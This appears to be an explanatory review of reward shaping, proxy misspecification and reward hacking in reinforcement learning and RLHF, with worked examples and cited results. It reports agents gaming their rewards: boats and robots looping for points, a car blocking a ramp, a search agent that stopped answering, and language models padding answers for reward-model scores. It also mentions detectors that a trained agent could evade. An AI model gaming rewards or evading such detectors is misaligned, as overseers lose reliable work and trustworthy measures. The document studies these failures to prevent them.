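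With discounting, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which is not usually zero for a loop, but the guarantee still holds. In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero if the potentials are bounded, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking.

The theorem has conditions that designers can easily break:

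- The task must be a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and Ng and colleagues assume a finite number of states.
- Φ must depend on the state alone. A bonus for each new target hit doesn't qualify if the target reappears and the agent can hit it again from the same state.
- The γ in the formula must be the one the agent uses. If a designer writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and trains with γ = 0.99, gaining 1 now and losing it 50 steps later leaves a discounted profit of about 0.39.
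- If episodes end, Φ must be zero in the final state. Otherwise the agent also earns reward according to where the episode stops.

Conversely, if a shaping reward doesn't have this form, adding it changes the best policy in at least one task. But if the designer knows more about a particular task, another form may be safe there. For example, a one-sided progress reward does no harm on a track where the agent can only move forward.

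Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, an agent that receives the shaping reward F makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with Φ added to its value estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good. Experience can correct that guess, but not a reward function that keeps rewarding the agent for moving in circles.

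Although the theorem dates from 1999, most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack its guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid running robot. Knox and colleagues point out that an unsafe shaping reward can make an agent learn faster while lowering the best performance it can reach, so a designer who sees the faster learning may miss the damage.

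Potential-based shaping alone wouldn't have fixed CoastRunners. The game's own reward came from hitting targets, and adding F to a reward doesn't change which policies are best under it, so circling the lagoon would still have been the best policy. To fix it, the designers would have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing and then use the boat's position along the course as the potential.

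### A clipped progress reward for language-model agents

Clipping F breaks the cancellation, as it did for the delivery robot that dropped three parcels at once and picked them up one by one. A sudden fall in the potential and a gradual recovery earn a profit, while a sudden rise and a gradual fall make a loss. An agent that can choose between them should therefore break things all at once and repair them slowly. (Multiplying F by a constant is harmless, because the result is the shaping reward for a potential multiplied by that constant.)

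Chen and colleagues found this problem in their own reward function, Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping (DARS). They train language models on many-step tasks, such as household chores in a text-based simulation or shopping on a mock website. An ordinary reward for success doesn't show which steps helped, so DARS also rewards progress. It splits each task into conditions that depend on one another. For instance, an agent has to find a cup before picking it up, and pick it up before putting it away. A second language model reads the finished episode and marks the steps at which the agent established, broke or repaired each condition.

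The potential is the average of the conditions' values. An unmet or broken condition counts as 0, and an established one counts as 1 unless it depends on something broken. In that case it counts as e^(−λd), where d is the number of links to the nearest broken condition and λ sets how fast credit fades. The reward for a step is the change in the potential, clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3 in most of the experiments. Chen and colleagues clip it to keep the progress rewards comparable in size to the reward for success.

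Suppose an agent has established all three conditions in a chain, with λ = 1, and then breaks the first. The second condition now counts for e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and the third for e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so the potential falls from 1 to (0 + 0.368 + 0.135)/3 ≈ 0.168. In the next step, the agent repairs the first condition, which restores the other two to full value, but the first doesn't count as established again until the agent establishes it in a third step.

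| Step | Potential afterwards | Change | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first condition | 0.168 | −0.832 | −0.3 |
| Repair it | 0.667 | +0.499 | +0.3 |
| Establish it again | 1 | +0.333 | +0.3 |
| Whole cycle | 1 | 0 | +0.3 |

After the cycle, the task is in the same state as before, but the agent has earned 0.3. An agent that establishes the three conditions in turn without mistakes gets 0.9, because each gain of 0.333 is also clipped to 0.3. One needless cycle raises its progress reward to 1.2. The agent gains reward from the cycle only if it spreads the recovery over two steps. If it repairs the condition and establishes it again in a single step, the gain of 0.832 is clipped to 0.3 and the cycle earns nothing.

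At least two changes would remove the agent's net gain from the cycle. Setting the limit at 1 would leave every reward unchanged, because the potential always lies between 0 and 1. The clipped-off amount could also be carried forward, an option Chen and colleagues programmed but didn't use in their reported runs. In the example, the agent would then receive −0.3 for the break, with −0.532 carried forward. The repair would offset most of that, so the agent would receive −0.033 at that step. The later gain of 0.333 would reach it as 0.3 and then 0.033. The cycle's rewards would total zero, provided the episode lasted long enough for the agent to receive the final 0.033.

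On the shopping task, the version without effective clipping also performed better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters bought a fully correct product in 67.7% of tests with a limit of 1, 63.0% with a limit of 0.3 and 65.9% with no progress reward. A second training run with the lower limit reached 63.2%, so the weaker result was probably not due to chance, although Chen and colleagues chose among settings on the same tasks they report. They attribute the difference to lost information rather than to agents that farm repairs, since opening or abandoning a product can change the potential by much more than 0.3.

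### Why the agents did not learn the cycle

Chen and colleagues checked whether training had taught the agents to exploit the clip. They counted how often an agent broke a condition and then repaired it in 57,600 episodes from three training runs on the household task. This happened in 1.2% to 1.5% of episodes. The share was 0.6% to 0.7% in the first 25 training steps, peaked at 1.6% to 2.3% in the middle of the runs and ended at 1.0% to 1.6%. It did not rise steadily, as it would have if the agents had been learning to break conditions in order to be rewarded for repairing them.

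They also compared each episode's clipped total with its unclipped total. Clipping lowered the total by 0.003 to 0.004 on average. It raised the total by more than 0.05 in 0.8% to 1.0% of episodes and lowered it by more than 0.05 in 2.9% to 3.3%. At least some of the losses come from clipping ordinary progress, as in the clean run that gets 0.9 instead of 1.

Several features of the setup probably kept the agent from exploiting the loophole. The agent has to lose 0.3 of reward before it can make a net gain, and it has to recover in two separate steps. It would seldom do this by accident. In runs with a larger model, only 0.4% of steps on the household task received a negative reward. The second language model also identifies repairs unreliably. When it read 1,000 failed episodes twice, between 54% and 65% of the repairs it marked in one reading appeared in the other, so the same cycle might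 produce a net gain one time and not the next.

Cycling also added no reward in successful episodes, because Chen and colleagues gave progress rewards only to failed episodes in these runs. Successful episodes kept only the reward for success, and with a discount factor of 0.95, a three-step detour cut the value of a later success by about 14%. An agent could therefore benefit from the loophole only in episodes it was going to fail anyway, and these became rarer as it improved.

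These results come from a small model and runs of 150 training steps, and the count covers one type of task. A more capable agent might notice the pattern, or a longer run might reach it by chance. A loophole remains in the reward function even if no agent has used it. Chen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the clipped reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

An earlier experiment of theirs on the same household task had a different result. They split a progress reward into its gains and its losses and trained one agent on each. The agent that received only the gains had, in effect, the bicycle's reward. Its rewarded events rose from 8.6 per episode in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second half, while its success rate fell from 17% to 14%. The agent that received only the losses succeeded about 3% of the time. An agent that received both avoided these failures. With gains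 only, an agent can get reward from any step it can undo and repeat, without taking a penalty first. That is much easier to discover by chance than a large break followed by a recovery in two parts. The experiment was preliminary, though, and because the fall in success was small, the doubling of rewarded events is the stronger evidence.

Another of their agents, trained to answer questions by searching an encyclopaedia, learned not to answer. Its progress reward counted each fact it found and, at the end, the answer. After 330 training steps it was running three searches on every test question and giving no answer, so its accuracy was zero. This failure doesn't depend on clipping. Unclipped progress rewards add up to the potential Φ at the end of the episode, where Φ should be zero but isn't, so an agent that finds every fact keeps most of the reward whether or not it answers. A correct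 answer would still have earned more, so the agent had also learned poorly. Chen and colleagues added a bonus for a supported answer and a penalty for giving none, and accuracy reached 41.6%, compared with 39.5% without progress rewards.

### Loops in a list of 62 examples

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss failures of this kind. Krakovna also maintains a public list of cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, to which anyone can submit entries through a form. A copy stored in 2024 contains 62. In at least seven of them, an agent repeats the same behaviour to collect the same reward. Besides the boat and the bicycle, these are:

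- a soccer robot with a reward for touching the ball, which stayed next to it and vibrated to touch it as often as possible;
- an agent in the Atari game Elevator Action that stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over;
- a pinball agent that nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch;
- an agent in Q*bert that lured an opponent off a cliff, earned enough points for an extra life and did it again;
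- an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that used a bug to stay in the treasure room and collect unlimited points.

The count depends on what qualifies as a loop. It could also include a robot that was supposed to follow a line but shuffled backwards along a straight stretch, or a Pong agent that exploited a learned reward by bouncing the ball back and forth. Loops occur in very different tasks and with different training methods (the Q*bert agent came from an evolutionary algorithm).

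Only the bicycle and the soccer robot went wrong because of a shaping reward, so potential-based shaping could have prevented only those two failures. In the other five cases, the game's own score rewarded the repetition. To stop it, a designer would have had to change the score, end the episode sooner or fix the bug.

Seven out of 62 is about 11%, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents learn loops, because the list contains only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. It omits agents that trained on similar rewards and behaved as intended, and it counts a behaviour once whether it appeared in one run or a thousand. Loops may well be overrepresented, because a burning boat circling a lagoon is easier to spot in a video than an agent that cuts a corner on one trip in fifty. The entries also aren't independent, since fourteen of them trace back to a single 2018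 paper on digital evolution by Lehman and colleagues. None of the cases is more recent than 2021.

Short summaries also leave out details that matter to the diagnosis. In the list, the bicycle circles the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point. On a circle centred on the goal, the distance to the goal never changes, so the bicycle would get no reward for getting closer. The Road Runner entry describes an agent that kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing on level 2, but omits the points it earned by replaying part of level 1.

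The list shows that such failures happen and that even designers who thought about their rewards missed them. To estimate how often they happen, researchers would need to choose the rewards first and then report what every agent did, including the ones that behaved well.

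## Nine proxy rewards tested in four simulated environments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxies, trained agents of many sizes on each, and reported all nine results, including those where the fault seemed to do no harm. Because they chose the faults themselves, their results don't show how often designers write faulty rewards by accident.

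### The environments and the results

Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments:

- **Traffic.** A few automated cars share the road with cars that follow a standard model of human driving. The agent sets the automated cars' acceleration, based on their own positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. In one layout a ramp joins a highway, and in another four lanes narrow to one.
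- **COVID.** Each day the agent raises, lowers or keeps one of five levels of restrictions. It receives test results but not the true number of infections.
- **River Raid.** In this Atari game, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.
- **Glucose.** Every five minutes the agent chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

The last two columns of the table show whether the true reward fell as the agents' networks grew, and whether behaviour changed suddenly at some size. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition.

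| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type of fault | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
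| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, with a sudden change of behaviour in four. The glucose result depends on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk, which the proxy rewarded. They count as failures because the true reward measures the cost to a patient with little money, including emergency visits, and the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with health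 as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised the cost of insulin.

Even among the cases classed as harmless, the shooting penalty sometimes led to an exploit. Some agents used a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, and earned a high reward for surviving without shooting.

### Misweighting, ontology and scope

A misweighted proxy includes the same considerations as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative weights. In River Raid, for example, the true reward penalizes jerky movement, and the proxy makes that penalty too small.

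A proxy has an ontological fault when it uses different considerations from the true reward to capture the same idea. The COVID proxy is based on infections and the severity of restrictions, but it omits political cost. The larger networks imposed restrictions early, before intensive care units showed signs of strain. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but the public might have resented rules with no visible reason.

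A proxy has a scope fault when it covers too small an area or too short a time. If a city measures traffic speed only on its highways, an agent can raise its reward by pushing congestion onto local streets.

These types overlap, since ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological ones. The misweighting result depends on how far the researchers moved each weight, so the comparison doesn't show that misweighting is safer.

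### The car that stopped on the ramp

The clearest exploit comes from the highway merge, where the agent's reward is the average speed of all cars and the true reward favours short commutes. It works as follows:

1. When an automated car merges from the ramp, the drivers behind it on the highway have to slow down.
2. Highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars, so their braking lowers the average speed.
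3. If the automated car stops on the ramp, its own speed drops to zero but the highway traffic no longer has to brake.
4. The average speed rises, while the people on the ramp never arrive.

Small networks learned to merge while slowing the others only slightly. Larger ones learned to stop.

An invented example shows how average speed, the proxy reward, can improve while average travel time gets worse. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and two on the ramp, and each has 2 km to travel. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 20 metres per second and arrives after 100 seconds. If they stay on the ramp, the other 20 speed up to 24 metres per second. The average speed rises to 480/22 ≈ 21.8, and 20 drivers save about 17 seconds each. But after an hour, the average travel time for all 22 cars has reached 403 seconds and is still rising. With these numbers, stopping on the ramp increases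 the proxy reward whenever it lets the highway cars drive more than 10% faster.

Laidlaw and colleagues later found that, in a similar merge, agents trained on average speed had a median true return of about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for a policy that imitates human drivers and −930 for agents trained on commute time.

### Clipping as a misweighting

Clipping is also a misweighting, but the weight depends on the size of the event. For a limit of c, a non-zero reward r keeps the fraction

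w(r) = min(1, c/|r|)

of its size. With c = 1, the delivery robot's small rewards keep their full weight, while its crash penalty keeps 0.1%. A designer who compares the clipped and original rewards on days when nothing exceeds the limit will find no difference. The fault in the River Raid proxy would be easier to notice, because it affects ordinary movement.

Clipping can make even a reward that measures the right thing exploitable. Suppose the traffic designer rewards short commutes but counts no more than 250 seconds for any car, so that a single breakdown doesn't disrupt training. Normal commutes of 100 seconds still count in full, but the two cars stuck on the ramp count as 250 seconds each, however long they wait. The average commute is then 98.5 seconds with the ramp blocked and 100 seconds with merging, so blocking the ramp earns a higher reward, as it does under the speed proxy.

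### Larger networks, longer training and finer control

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment. They also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one environment:

- **Training time.** In River Raid, longer training on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. The table lists this kind of fault as harmless, so the count of five depends partly on what the researchers varied.
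- **Action resolution.** In traffic, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward.
- **Observation noise.** In the COVID simulator, more testing gave the agent better information. The proxy reward stayed similar and the true reward fell slightly.

The last two results are weaker evidence that capable agents exploit proxies better. If the proxy reward doesn't rise, the agents have only moved to other policies that earn about the same proxy reward.

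With the penalty for shooting, larger networks earned more of both the proxy and the true reward because they flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew. That warning was reasonable in 2022, but the evidence for it came from small networks, and increasing their size did no harm in four of the nine cases.

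The proxies were positively correlated with the true rewards in most cases, even where the agents hacked the reward. Pan and colleagues measured this over 30 episodes per agent and found a negative correlation only for average speed and commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for that pair, but they measured it moment by moment under human-like driving. The results can differ because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when everyone merges, but not when an agent holds up the ramp.

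### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

In real traffic or a real epidemic, it may be impossible to measure the true reward often enough to notice a sudden fall. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward, and the team excluded ambiguous cases, which left 74 policies, 38 of them problematic.

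Their detectors run the unknown policy and compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situations. Each detector uses one of two standard distances between probability distributions, Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger, and scores the policy by the mean or range of that distance over the run. The table shows how often each detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

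| Case | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% in at least one case, and a designer couldn't tell in advance which detector to use. The samples are also tiny. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, so each of the 21 pairs accounts for almost five percentage points of the result.

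Comparing actions can also miss the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a glucose policy that is only slightly more likely than a sensible one to give a little less insulin. Over time, this small difference moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with a detector would be optimising against it and could learn to evade it.

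### Hackable pairs of rewards

Could a designer find a proxy that is safe to optimise without any detector? In principle almost no proxy is safe, as Skalse and colleagues proved, but their definition is strict. For a given environment and set of policies, they call two reward functions hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

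They illustrate this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each room, as clipping at 1 would. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the proxy gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms together are worth only 2.5. So clipping is safe here only while the largest reward is no greater than the other two combined.

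If the robot can act at random, even the first pair is hackable. A policy that cleans only the kitchen with 90% probability is worth 1.8 on average but gets an average of 0.9 from the proxy. A policy that always cleans only the attic is worth 1 and gets 1, so the proxy gives the worse policy a higher reward.

The general argument also relies on choosing randomly between policies. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither reward gives all policies the same expected return. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. An agent can choose between these two at the start of each episode, taking the best with probability λ, so that both expected returns rise linearly with λ. Take any other policy. Its expected return equals the mixture's at λ = α under the first reward and at λ = β under the second. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between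 them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. Therefore α and β must be equal for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that can't remember a choice made at the start. It also holds when the policies are limited to nearly optimal ones, or to those that almost always take one particular action in each state. But for a finite set of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. It can rank two policies as equal where the true reward ranks one higher, as long as it never reverses the true reward's order.

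### Angles, walls and early stopping

Training may never reach the policies that make a proxy hackable, so *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines the path that training takes. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, this would mean that the true reward first rises with the proxy and then falls.

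They describe each policy by its occupancy measure,

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

which is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of η(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions. When there are finitely many of both, the possible occupancy measures form a many-dimensional solid with flat walls, and each reward function points in some direction within it. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, both rise at first. When the policy reaches a wall, it has to slide along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

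As an example, take a square in which x measures how smoothly the automated cars drive and y measures how often they hold up the ramp, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y, so the angle between them is about 53°. Starting from (0, 0), training moves in the direction (2, 1) and reaches the edge of the square at (1, 0.5), where the true reward is 1.5. After that, only increasing y can raise the proxy. At the corner (1, 1), the proxy has risen from 2.5 to 3, but the true reward has fallen to 1.

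If a designer knows that the angle is at most θ, Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖.

Here J is the expected proxy return and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, counting only directions in which occupancy measures can vary. The left-hand side is the proxy gained per unit of distance. Once it drops below the limit, some possible true reward within the angle would fall if training continued. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.)

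In the square, the limit is 0.8 × √5 ≈ 1.79. The proxy rises by √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by only 1 on the second, so the rule stops training at the wall and keeps the true reward at 1.5. But the true reward might lie at the same angle on the other side of the proxy, as 0.4x + 2.2y. In that case it would rise from 1.5 to 2.6 along the wall, and stopping at the wall would lose 42% of the 2.6. The designer can't tell from the proxy alone which case applies.

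Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented this every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Smaller angles usually meant smaller losses. The 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because designers don't choose their rewards at random.

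### How well the assumptions fit trained agents

Both theories assume finitely many states and actions, whereas the traffic simulator has continuous positions, speeds and accelerations. A designer could divide these into small steps, but this would create an enormous number of states. The impossibility proof of Skalse and colleagues also applies only to sets of policies that include every slight variation of at least one policy. A neural network with far fewer parameters than the environment has states can't produce all those variations, so the proof doesn't establish whether an unhackable proxy exists for it.

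Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as evidence of hackability under this definition, although an agent trained on the proxy would have little reason to adopt that policy.

The early-stopping rule assumes that each stretch of training gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before. Training a neural network may not meet this assumption, because a change to the network's parameters affects many states at once. According to Karwowski and colleagues, this can make the rule stop at a worse point but can't make it unsafe. If the angle estimate is too small, however, the rule may give no protection. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but designers often use proxies to avoid needing such judgements. Estimating occupancy measures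 from simulated runs can also take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

Readers of the researchers' blog post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, disputed whether it is sensible to assume a small angle. John Wentworth objected that real proxies usually fail because they stop resembling the goal in new situations, as when people farm snakes to collect a bounty meant to reduce the number of snakes. One of the researchers replied that the angle covers all states and actions evenly, while a designer sees only a few, so two rewards can look close even when the angle between them is large. This answers the objection within the theory, but it also means a designer can't safely infer the angle from ordinary behaviour.

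The geometry also doesn't predict the sudden changes Pan and colleagues found between networks of different sizes, because it describes one path through the possible policies and has no term for network size. It may explain why a policy that raises average speed eventually lengthens commutes, but not how large a network must be before it learns to stop the car.

### Staying close to a known policy

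Laidlaw and colleagues avoid both the strict definition and the angle by starting from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated (r > 0) over the states and actions that this policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that, under the conditions of its main theorem, the best policy for its repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy.

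This definition is more practical but can overlook the harm from clipping. Suppose the base policy for the delivery robot always drives, and each trip counts as one decision. Each trip has only two outcomes, a delivery or a crash, so the clipped and original rewards correlate perfectly, even though clipping makes the robot accept far more risk. A robot that always drives does no worse than the base policy, so the definition doesn't count its behavior as reward hacking, even if it should have stayed in the depot.

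For policies that visit only states and actions the base policy also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The term χ² grows as the agent spends more time in situations that are rare under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, which no longer guarantees an improvement.

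The remedy subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return. The comparison method instead penalises differences in action probabilities, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The table gives median true returns over five training runs, with traffic and glucose returns in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
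| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all three environments, but how much it improved on the base policy varied widely. In traffic, it achieved about 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. It achieved 86% in glucose but only 11% in the pandemic simulator, where the best variant reached 21%. Staying close to an existing policy gives up the most improvement when much better policies behave very differently from it.

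These figures use the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. In traffic, the best strength was 0.00004. At 0.00001 the median return was −54,350, almost as bad as with no penalty. Under the theory, the strength would be at most about 0.0002 here. At that value the return was −1,850, still better than the base policy, so it seems safer to start with a strong penalty and accept a smaller improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking occurred without a penalty. The experiments are therefore a good test of the remedy, but they don't measure how often agents need it.

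Laidlaw and colleagues also used clipping in their remedy, because its penalty grows exponentially as behaviour departs from the base policy, which can make training unstable. They capped the term added to each reward at 10 in the traffic simulator and 0.1 in the pandemic simulator. Beyond the cap, the penalty stops growing, so an agent could still gain from extreme behaviour if the proxy reward were high enough.

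## Bounded rewards in the training of language models

Developers of language models routinely keep the trained policy close to a known one, and the proxy reward is usually computed by another neural network. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then train the language model on the reward model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

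### Scores learned from comparisons

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard arrangement. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). It trains on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring y to y′ is

P(y beats y′) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))),

so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. The language model then maximises its average score minus β times the KL divergence from its starting version, so the constant β sets the cost of moving away from that version.

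The score compresses many qualities into one number, and a reward model can learn to reward features that merely accompany good answers, such as length or a confident tone. Its training data also contains few of the unusual answers that a language model may produce once it trains on the score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from its training runs. One model, asked to plan slides on chip design in aerospace, strung technical words together in meaningless sentences. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length without giving a price.

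### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

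They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n and

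R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β isn't the cost of movement above). Under the first formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second it takes about 2.7 times the peak distance to lose the whole gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

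Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. The KL penalty, which many developers rely on to prevent reward hacking, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result could depend on their training settings.

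The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain it. If the error is independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises expected quality, though by less than it would without the noise. The experiment also leaves out the errors of human judges, who sometimes prefer the wrong answer, because it treats the gold model as right by definition.

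*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived a new law that includes the amount of comparison data. It explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, which they obtained with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

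The decline doesn't happen in every run. When Fu and colleagues trained four language models with PPO on the same data, three eventually got worse as their scores rose, and two of those collapsed. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved gradually throughout.

### Capping the reward

If high scores are unreliable, a designer can cap the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed such a cap, which removes the incentive for strategies with a small chance of an enormous reward. The paper also gives two limits. A cap doesn't prevent hacks that earn an ordinary reward, such as a cleaning robot closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. A designer may also need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step, since an agent can collect many small rewards. The second limit matters less in ordinary RLHF, where a language model usually gets one score for the whole answer.

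Fu and colleagues compared several ways of bounding the score. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs in the same order as the dataset's labels. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

and r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model. (They average over several such answers, but one works about as well.) By the formula for comparisons, this is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the new answer beats the old one. It lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest when the two answers score the same, and levels off as the lead grows.

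The table shows results on two benchmarks of general questions after one pass through the training data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each model's answers with the starting model's and adjusts for length. MT-Bench grades conversations from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Grade, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
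| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score standardised by its running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping was no better than the raw score, and the clipped model's answers were more than three times as long as the starting model's. In this form of clipping, the limits move with the running mean, so the ceiling rises as the language model learns to earn higher scores, and there is always more reward to gain. That probably explains the failure, because fixed ceilings helped in a separate test, and lower ones helped more. The result is therefore weak evidence against fixed ceilings.

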